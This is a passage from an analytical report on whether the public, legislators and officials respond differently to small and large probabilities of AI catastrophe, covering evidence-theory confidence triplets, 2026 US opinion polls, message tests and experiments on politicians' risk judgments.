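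The median doesn't show what share of people give estimates at or above a relevant threshold, which is often more useful to a policymaker. If a policy is worth adopting only when the risk is at least 10%, six of the ten people in the example should support it. If the threshold is 40%, only three should.

Some people may answer 50% to mean that they have no idea, not to give a probability. No method of averaging the answers can separate them from people who weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

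### Asking for evidence and ignorance separately

Lohn proposes to separate them by asking more questions. An expert's view becomes a "confidence triplet", written [C, N, I], where C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is their certainty that it won't, and I is their ignorance. The three add up to one. From these numbers Lohn calculates:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

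Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a catastrophe will happen, and Plausibility measures how far the evidence against that claim falls short of ruling it out. Both come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976.

For the die with one starred face, two blank faces and three hidden ones, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is 1/6, Plausibility is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6, and the probability is 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

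The same method shows how little a p(doom) of 25% reveals on its own.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| No ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost complete ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An almost completely ignorant expert would say 25% if a journalist asked how likely a catastrophe is, but one in a thousand if asked how certain they were that it would happen. Two figures that look like a major disagreement could therefore come from the same person without any change of opinion.

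Lohn shows that this could in principle account for part of the 250-fold gap in the adversarial collaboration. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has a probability of 25%. They have the same Belief but disagree about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much remains unknown. Lohn doubts that the real groups fit this pattern exactly because, judging by the groups' arguments, the concerned experts also seem to have seen more evidence for a catastrophe.

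The triplets also let an analyst discount an expert without changing the expert's probability. Suppose an expert gives [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers them only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The probability is still 20%, but Plausibility rises from 20% to 76% because the expert's evidence of safety also counts for less.

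### Problems with the triplets

Lohn's formula for probability ignores the third number, ignorance. Another common rule divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 49.9% instead of 25%. Lohn's formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence against a catastrophe. It turns [0.001, 0, 0.999] into a probability of 100%, even though there is almost no evidence.

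Combining several experts' estimates requires further choices. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and the other is 20% confident. The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for combining the two experts' estimates.

| What the analyst assumes | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is all ignorance | 32% | 100% |
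| The rest is all evidence of safety, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is all evidence of safety, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable, Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable and both use the same evidence | 5.2% | 75% |

The two rules differ in how they treat conflict between the experts. In the second and third rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the other two numbers so that they sum to 1.

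Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts have mostly read the same papers and heard the same arguments, so the last row, which uses a method similar to averaging, probably fits their situation best. But two experts who differ by only five percentage points can produce a Belief anywhere between 3% and 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. Asking the experts for full triplets would show how to assign the remainder, but not which rule to use.

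It is also unclear whether experts can provide these numbers accurately. Lohn notes that analysts' Belief and Plausibility figures might be less accurate than their probabilities, because they have had more practice with probabilities. The figures might also be more accurate, if judging a source's reliability is easier than judging whether its claim is true. Lohn's main purpose is to help policymakers understand the uncertainty rather than to get more accurate numbers. Lohn advises them to keep asking for a probability but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

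Lohn reports no test of whether this would change their decisions, and says that Belief and Plausibility have not yet been explored for AI risk. According to Lohn, Rosenberg and colleagues have since written that such alternatives to probability deserve more weight.

An experiment could give officials the same policy proposal and one of three descriptions of an expert's view: a 25% probability alone, the same probability with strong evidence on both sides, or the same probability with almost no evidence. If the three groups chose different policies or accepted different costs, the extra information would have changed how they used the number. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive action. They might also mislead, because a hurried official could easily take "99.7% plausible" to mean that a catastrophe is almost certain. The experiment should also ask officials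 what they think the figures mean.

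## Polls and message tests on AI catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have compared worry or policy support between people randomly assigned to be told that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and people told that it is 10%. Existing polls and message tests about AI can answer the question only indirectly. Polls show how many people think AI might destroy humanity, and a few show whether those people also want more done about it. Message tests show whether an argument changes people's p(doom) or makes them more willing to act, though hardly any measure both.

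It is also hard to interpret a poll in which people who think extinction is likely are more likely to want stricter rules. They may differ from others in their politics, their trust in technology companies and much else, and those differences, rather than the probability, may explain their policy views.

### The polls of September 2026

After several leaders of AI companies warned publicly about the technology's dangers in September 2026, pollsters asked Americans what they thought. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed on 18 September and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. YouGov published *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about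 AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Pollster | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
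| YouGov, on extinction | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Concerned: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| YouGov, on AI risks in general | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| CBS News | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figure for liberals had risen by 19 points, while the figure for conservatives had hardly changed. Both groups had seen the same progress in AI and could read the same experts' estimates, so something other than those estimates must have shaped their concern. Politics is an obvious candidate, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction.

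Not every measure rose. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Support for a pause also looks fairly steady, although pollsters have worded the question differently. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimated that 51% would support a temporary pause on some types of AI development and 25% would oppose it. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

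### What "moderate" and "almost certain" can hide

None of these pollsters asked for a number. People who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% could both truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are "very concerned". British polling has the same limitation. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings, and in its daily question of 10 September 2026 YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance seems realistic may depend on whether respondents compare it with asteroid strikes or car crashes.

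The word "risk" makes this worse because it can refer to how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, or both. One respondent may call a 0.1% chance of extinction "significant" because extinction would be terrible, while another may call a 10% chance "moderate" because it lies partway between impossible and certain. The first would then appear more alarmed in the poll, despite thinking extinction is less likely.

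Some pollsters ask about likelihood directly, but in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Very likely" suggests a probability well above 10%. But the question covered any significant harm and assumed poor safeguards, so we can infer little about p(doom) from the answers.

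The 17% of American adults in the Politico poll who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" are harder to explain. Taken literally, their answer implies a probability near Yampolskiy's 99.99% and far above the AI researchers' 2023 median of 5%, and some of them surely mean it.

Others may have been thinking of a very long period. The Express Tribune describes the question as being about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, and gives no deadline. Someone who puts the chance at 10% by 2100, and expects the danger to continue at the same rate, should consider the catastrophe 95% likely within about 2,100 years, so the same person could answer "almost certain" to a question with no deadline and "10%" to a question about 2100.

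The answer scale may have contributed too, because it mixed a probability ("almost certain") with sizes of risk ("significant" and "moderate"). People who were frightened or angry about AI and wanted to say so as strongly as possible had to choose an option that also implied near-certainty. Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking the same people for a percentage and a date. Until they do, the 17% is better read as a measure of strong alarm than as an estimate of how many people have a p(doom) above 95%.

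### Expecting extinction without making it a priority

People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't seem to rank it much higher among the country's problems, as they would if they acted on that belief. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 25% in the title are those who thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

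Subtracting one figure from the other gives a rough comparison. About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely named AI (about 2% of all voters), compared with about 5% of the remaining voters. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate in the first group could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even so, the two groups held very different beliefs about extinction, with little or no difference in how often they named AI as a priority.

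The poll let voters name only two top issues, which is a demanding test of urgency. A voter who expects extinction in 50 years may still care more about this year's rent, or may doubt that any government can prevent it. The poll also came before the September warnings. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people who put a high probability on extinction will automatically treat it as urgent. It also fits with Coleman and colleagues' finding that people's priorities don't match their own stated thresholds.

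People's daily worry about AI also doesn't match the probabilities they state. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 15%, yet 68% of adults worried at most a little in daily life about AI's possible negative effects. An estimate of 15% would be alarming for almost any other danger to one's life. Either many people didn't mean the number they gave, or they believed it but didn't worry much about it.

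The "CAIS statement" in that title is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published in May 2023. According to the statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability. In the same survey, 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Since 13% thought there was no chance of extinction, at least half of those who disagreed must have thought it was possible.

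Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the reasons people gave for rejecting the statement: 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 8.8% thought AI would stay under human control, and many others argued that different threats were more imminent. So probability matters to some opponents, but others seem to object to the priority given to AI over other threats, and a different estimate might not change their minds.

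### Support for policies among the unworried

The September polls show only a loose link between concern and policy support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 13% of Americans must therefore support the standards without reporting that concern. Only 9% opposed the standards, so even if all of them came from the unconcerned quarter of the population, most of that quarter did not oppose the standards.

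The standards seem to have few drawbacks and have other benefits, such as preventing fraud or cyberattacks, so support for them can't show whether people distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 10% chance. Slowing or stopping AI development would have larger drawbacks, and Quinnipiac's question about it divided people more. Thirty per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Since 38% were very concerned about human survival, at least 8% were very concerned but didn't choose to stop.

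In the Politico poll, too, seeing a risk and wanting a pause did not always go together. At least a moderate risk of destruction was seen by 63%, and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Only 37% called the risk "significant" or "almost certain", so at least 11% wanted a pause without giving either answer. Both shares could be much larger, because the groups may overlap less than these minimums assume.

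Concern and support for a pause rise together across groups. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, the figures were 60% and 44%. This pattern is consistent with ordinal sensitivity, but party loyalty could explain both differences. A Trump voter may oppose a pause because the president does, and then rate the risk lower to be consistent.

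*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links fear of AI to support for stricter regulation using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that shows how the probability of one answer changes with another. Among respondents who thought current regulation was not strict enough, 59.8% strongly feared that AI could become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought regulation was appropriate. The reason for this link is unclear. Fear could lead people to want stricter rules, or a general distrust of technology could cause both. Even among people who think current regulation is too strict, the model estimates that 72.9% support AI-specific legal requirements.

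How much people fear AI also doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which people placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and used another seven-point scale to say whether it requires regulation. Someone who expects AI to bring great wealth but also a 10% chance of extinction might choose the middle of the first scale, and so might someone who expects modest benefits and a few lost jobs. If the first person wanted much more regulation than the second, their answers on the risk scale wouldn't explain why.

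### A survey that measured likelihood, severity and policy

A better test would ask each person how likely an AI catastrophe is, how bad it would be and what governments should do. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) collected all three in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023, they asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms over the next decade or two, from lost privacy to human extinction. For each harm, respondents used sliders to rate its likelihood from 0% to 100% and its impact from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They then chose whether AI progress should accelerate, continue at its current rate, slow down or stop indefinitely.

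Both groups thought existential harms were less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. People can therefore judge likelihood and severity separately when a survey asks about each, which we would not expect under pure probability neglect. This doesn't show that they consider both when they choose a policy.

Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and they also wanted slower progress. This is consistent with people taking probability into account when deciding how fast AI should progress. But the two groups also differed in their severity ratings, age, income and profession, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of likelihood. Despite their different estimates, more than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations, rather than companies or national governments, to manage most of the risks.

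Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test whether the individual voters who thought extinction more likely also wanted slower AI progress, which would be the most helpful thing to know. Their model of preferred pace estimated what share of each group chose each option, but did not use likelihood ratings to explain the choice. They published the anonymised data, so another researcher could run the test. It would have to account for the other 17 harms, because a voter might want to slow AI down to protect jobs, without considering extinction.

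The slider would still be too coarse to record a belief that the risk is one in a thousand. It starts at 0% and moves in steps of one percentage point, so a person who believes this has to choose 0% or 1%.

### Changing p(doom) with an argument

Message tests have an advantage over polls because researchers can see how people's answers change after they read something. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the main poll, 500 people estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again.

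The arguments had little effect. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with both the starting average of 24% and the gap between one in a thousand and one in ten.

Some of the changes in people's estimates were probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often than people who typed a number, perhaps because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. How compelling people found an argument evidently had little to do with whether they changed their estimate. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their p(doom). One participant rated an argument four out of five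 for how compelling it was and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

In the first of the four polls, each argument came with objections to it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Estimates went up overall in later polls, after AI Impacts removed the objections. The size of the objections' effect is uncertain because the first poll had only 40 people, but the imbalance was large, with three times as many people lowering their estimates as raising them.

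The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates use it often. According to a reader's comment under the post, the argument included the claim that experts give human extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". The median participant started at 11%, so a typical participant who took the experts' figure seriously had good reason to lower their estimate, and the argument may have reassured people instead of alarming them.

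If that explanation is right, it is some evidence that people use a probability they read, at least when they state their own. But if AI Impacts divided the 500 readers evenly, each argument had only about 45, so the last-place result could be due to chance. The polls also did not measure support for any policy, so nobody knows whether the people who lowered their p(doom) became less willing to slow AI down.

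With small changes, this poll would test whether people respond differently to small and large probabilities of AI catastrophe. In the comments on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, one reader wanted to see the effect of citing particular experts with more extreme views, such as Hinton or LeCun. That would mix the effect of the number with the effect of the expert's reputation. It would be cleaner to keep the sentence and its source the same, replace 5% with 0.1% for some readers and 10% for others, and then ask everyone what they would give up to reduce the risk.

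Participants' starting estimates would affect the results of such a test. Someone who already puts the risk at 11% learns little from reading "10%", but "0.1%" is about a hundred times lower than their own estimate. The experiment would therefore mainly show whether a low figure reassures people, not whether a high one alarms them. Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they believed the figure they read.

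### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigners care less about p(doom) than about whether people will act. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, tested which messages might move people to act (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

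Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely than losing their job. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents did rate existential harms as less likely than economic ones. The low score would then be a sign that people consider probability rather than neglect it.

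Judged by expected harm, ranking the existential messages last would be hard to justify even if the risk of extinction were 0.1%, since many people would consider eight million expected deaths worse than widespread unemployment. But participants were choosing the message most likely to make them act, and a person may see more point in a petition about children's chatbots than in one about the end of the world. The test was designed to compare themes and styles of persuasion, not probabilities, so it can't show whether the existential messages would have done better if they had mentioned a 10% risk rather than a 0.1% risk.

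Participants' own estimates of the probability of catastrophe might have shown why the existential messages ranked low. If participants with high estimates had ranked these messages much higher than participants with low estimates did, this would suggest that doubt about the probability had lowered the messages' ranking. If both groups had ranked them last, the subject or the wording would more likely be the problem.

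With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can strongly affect the theme's result. One mental health message, in which a chatbot therapist left someone unsure what was real, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. People picked the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction involve deaths on a huge scale but did better than those about existential risk, so large numbers of deaths alone do not seem to put people off. In Quinnipiac's later poll, too, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

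Another limit of the method is that participants had to choose a best and a worst message each time, so some theme had to come last even if every message would have moved many people to act. The ranking can help a campaigner choose between extinction and jobs as a subject, but it does not show that a message about extinction has no effect.

### An audience at Harvard

Only one of these message tests measured both p(doom) and priority before and after the message. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. He gave a 13-minute talk, had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin that included counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After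 a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median p(doom), as a range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean p(doom) | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The probability question covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The question about priority used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement.

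Both p(doom) and priority rose, as we would expect if people base their priorities on probability. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range of probabilities and six to a lower one, while the number who strongly agreed that the risk should be a priority rose from 65 to 76. Kestin and Soares report that probability and confidence tended to rise together, but not whether the people who raised their probabilities were the same ones who gave the risk higher priority. A speaker can also make a danger feel more important without changing anyone's estimate of its probability, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to give the answers they thought the speaker wanted.

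Everyone heard the same talk, so the event had no comparison group and did not compare one probability with another. Most of the audience already had strong views, since they had chosen to attend an event about a book that predicts everyone will die. On the priority question, 65 of the 89 strongly agreed from the start, so only 24 could have moved higher. The effect was strongest among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

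The answer ranges were wide. The lowest was "under 5%", and an estimate of 10% fell into the next. Someone whose estimate moved from 0.1% to 4% would have stayed in the same range, while a move from 39% to 41% would have counted as a change.

Comparing the Harvard audience with the general public gives a rough idea of how priority varies with p(doom) over a wider range. Before the talk, the audience's median p(doom) was about 50%, and 93% agreed with the statement. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the median was 15% and 59% agreed. The group with the higher median gave the risk more priority, but the questions had different deadlines and conditions. Agreement also varies a good deal even without a change in p(doom). Another national poll in 2023 found 70% agreement with the same statement, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%.

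Audience members did not need a high p(doom) to agree with the statement. Before the event, 43% put the risk below 40%, but only 7% did not agree that it should be a global priority, so at least 36% agreed despite putting the risk below 40%. The statement mentions no policy or trade-off, so it is easy to agree with at almost any probability above zero.

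## Experiments with politicians, officials and intelligence analysts

Voters can pressure a government, but legislators and officials decide its AI policy, sometimes with advice from intelligence analysts. These people make high-stakes decisions for a living and have staff to check their calculations, so they might use probabilities better than the public does. In experiments, they do somewhat better on some tasks and the same or worse on others.

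### Two heads in a row

Pollsters have twice asked British MPs the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The correct answer is 25% (50% × 50%). Masters reports in *Behind the numbers* that 40% of 97 MPs answered correctly in late 2011 and 52% of 101 MPs did in the winter of 2021–22. The most common wrong answer was 50%, which 45% of MPs gave in the first round and 32% in the second, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*.

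The public did worse. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?*, a survey of 2,001 UK adults, one in four answered correctly and two in five said 50%. The MPs in 2011 chose from five listed percentages, so random guessing would have been right about 20% of the time, not far below the public's score.

Allowing for sampling error, Masters estimates that between 41% and 61% of all MPs would have answered correctly in the second round, so MPs probably do perform better than the public. It is less certain that they have improved since 2011. The interval for the change runs from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 24, and the first survey was face to face while the second was online, where MPs could take more time.

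Many MPs also overrated their own skill. About 75% of those in the first round said they felt confident with numbers, according to the Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?*. Since 60% failed to give the right answer, at least 35% must have felt confident and still failed. An MP who thinks two fifty-fifty steps have a combined chance of 50% would badly overestimate a p(doom) calculated from a chain of steps, like Growiec and Prettner's.

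A harder question in the second round is closer to the problem of small probabilities. MPs were told that a virus test wrongly gives a positive result to one in 1,000 people who don't have the virus, and were asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus. Only 16% chose the right answer, that they didn't have enough information.

The main missing information was how common the virus is. Suppose the test catches every real case. If 0.1% of people have the virus, testing 1,000 people produces about one true positive and one false positive, so a positive result means a 50% chance of infection. If 10% have it, the test produces about 100 true positives and one false positive, and the chance is 99%. Similarly, how alarming a warning sign from an AI system should be depends partly on how likely a catastrophe seemed beforehand.

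### Risky choices in parliament

Legislators in several countries have also taken part in experiments on risky choices. In one well-known task, a disease threatens 600 people and the participant chooses between two programmes. The first will certainly save 200 people. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the first means that 400 people will certainly die.

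In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave this task to 154 MPs and 1,557 citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* contains the detailed results.

| | Chose the gamble when told of lives saved | Chose the gamble when told of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| MPs | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% |

Changing the wording raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points among MPs and 35 among citizens, although the probabilities and the number of deaths stayed the same. Legislators might therefore react differently to "a 90% chance that humanity survives" and "a 10% chance of extinction". But the task didn't vary the probabilities, and neither of them was close to one in a thousand. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) used the same task with 139 MPs, so their study has the same limitation.

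In another of Sheffer and colleagues' experiments, MPs did worse than citizens. A government had invested $500 million in a loan programme that returned less than officials had promised, and the officials now wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. Of 382 MPs, 84% would have agreed to the request, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. The size of the shortfall made little difference to MPs, of whom 86% agreed when it was $50 million and 81% when it was $200 million.

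Dutch MPs did better on a test more directly about small probabilities. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave them standard gambles with real payoffs and hypothetical political decisions. The MPs departed from expected utility theory, the usual standard for rational choice under risk, in the way prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. According to a later summary in Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, the MPs were less prone than students to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

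A straighter weighting curve would help people distinguish the two AI estimates, though perhaps not enough. On Prelec's curve with α = 0.65, a one-in-ten risk gets only six times the weight of a one-in-a-thousand risk, though it is 100 times as likely. If politicians' α were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would get about 16 times the weight, which is a large improvement but still far from 100.

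Linde and Vis also found that when an outcome's effects on votes and policy conflicted, votes seemed to matter more to whether MPs saw the outcome as a gain or a loss. A legislator who understands that 10% is a hundred times 0.1% may still treat the two probabilities alike if neither would lose them their seat.

Other evidence also suggests that politicians differ only partly from other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports an experiment in which elected politicians violated expected utility theory but seemed more rational than students. Politicians may also like risk more. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, surveyed members of the Bundestag in late 2011 and found them far more willing to take risks than the average person, and more willing than even the self-employed. Willingness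 to take risks is separate from sensitivity to probability, because it can raise the probability of catastrophe at which a politician would stop AI development without making 0.1% and 10% seem the same.

### Twenty-three troublemakers or fifty-three

Scope insensitivity is also common among people who spend public money. Vis and Stolwijk asked 211 councillors in 27 of the larger Dutch municipalities how much of their budget they would allocate to people causing a nuisance in their town. Some read that there were 23 such people and others that there were 53. Both groups allocated about the same amount, even though they agreed, when asked directly, that the budget should depend on the number of people. Students in the same experiment allocated more when told there were 53.

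Surprisingly, the councillors did worse, even though setting budgets is part of their job. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that councillors answer quickly because the task is routine for them, while students have to think about it. The experiment is a mild test, because 53 is only 2.3 times 23 and some costs, such as hiring one more warden, don't depend on the number of troublemakers.

When the same councillors estimated probabilities themselves, they rated an earthquake in the province of Groningen as more likely than a natural disaster of any kind in the eastern half of the Netherlands, which includes Groningen. The difference was only just statistically significant, but the students made the same mistake, and apparently so did the AI researchers who gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI in general.

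### US officials and an impact calculator

The most informative experiment on officials is in Toma and Bell's *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022). They recruited 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, most fairly senior, whose jobs involve evidence about government programmes. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would consider each one worth funding, from a list of options between under $1,000 and $1 billion.

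The descriptions varied in three ways: how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved the final goal or only a step towards it. For instance, a programme might persuade people to click on an advert for a health group, with a note that one in 100 of them would go on to join. Toma and Bell multiplied these features together to get the total impact in person-years. If a programme reaches a million people, raises the share who click by ten percentage points for one year, and leads one in 100 of those extra clickers to join, its impact is

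1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years.

Across the versions of a programme, the impact could be 10, 100 or 1,000 times that of the weakest version. The researchers then estimated an elasticity, which shows how closely valuations follow impact:

ratio of valuations = (ratio of impacts)^elasticity.

An elasticity of 1 means that valuations rise in proportion to impact, and an elasticity of 0 means that impact makes no difference. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they would value a programme with a hundred times the impact only about 4.6 times as highly. Given the margin of error, that figure could be from about 2.4 to 8.8 times.

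Toma and Bell also tried two ways to help officials. In one, officials saw two versions of a programme side by side instead of one version alone. In the other, an "impact calculator" converted each possible cost into a cost per person helped per year, which officials could have worked out themselves from the description. The researchers ran a similar experiment on 500 members of the US public.

| Group and format | Elasticity | Increase in valuation for a hundredfold impact |
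|---|---|---|
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 2.6 times |
| Public, with an aid | 0.42 | 7 times |
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 4.6 times |
| Officials, impact calculator | 0.53 | 11 times |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | 15 times |

The officials were more sensitive than the public, but having an aid made more difference than being an official. Members of the public with an aid were at least as sensitive as officials without one. Giving the public both aids at once roughly doubled the improvement.

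Simple changes in presentation had large effects, so the low starting elasticity can't just reflect what officials value. Toma and Bell attribute much of it to the difficulty of turning several facts into one sum of money. Officials who felt more certain of their answers were also more sensitive to impact, which fits Enke and Graeber's theory of cognitive uncertainty. It is less clear whether experience helps. The 2022 paper reports that officials with more experience of such assessments were more sensitive, but *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the World Bank's summary of the research, reports no correlation with experience of evaluation.

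Showing the two versions side by side may have exaggerated the improvement, as it can in laboratory experiments, because they differed in only one feature. Only 13% of the 1,469 people invited completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in evidence.

None of the programmes aimed to prevent a disaster, so the experiment measured sensitivity to the size of a benefit, not the probability of a harm. The closest feature to a probability was the chance that an intermediate step would lead to the final goal, such as a one in 100 chance that someone who clicks will join. Officials were no more sensitive to this feature than to the others. Its elasticity was 0.23, which implies that a hundredfold difference in the chance would change their valuations about threefold. If they treated p(doom) the same way, they would give the higher of the two AI estimates about three times as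 much weight as the lower.

### New evidence and how much to trust it

Officials usually form a view from one estimate of AI risk and then hear another from someone else. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how people revise their views in response to new information. Their sample was 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers from government agencies and ministries. The rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations.

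Participants estimated how much a programme such as cash payments to poor families would increase school enrolment, by spreading probabilities over a range of possible effects. They then saw results from two further studies and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville describe each change with the formula

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate).

A person with k = 0 ignores the new result, and a person with k = 1 adopts it completely. Someone who expected a rise of two percentage points, saw a result of four and revised their estimate to three has a k of 0.5. A careful person's k should be smaller when the new result is less precise.

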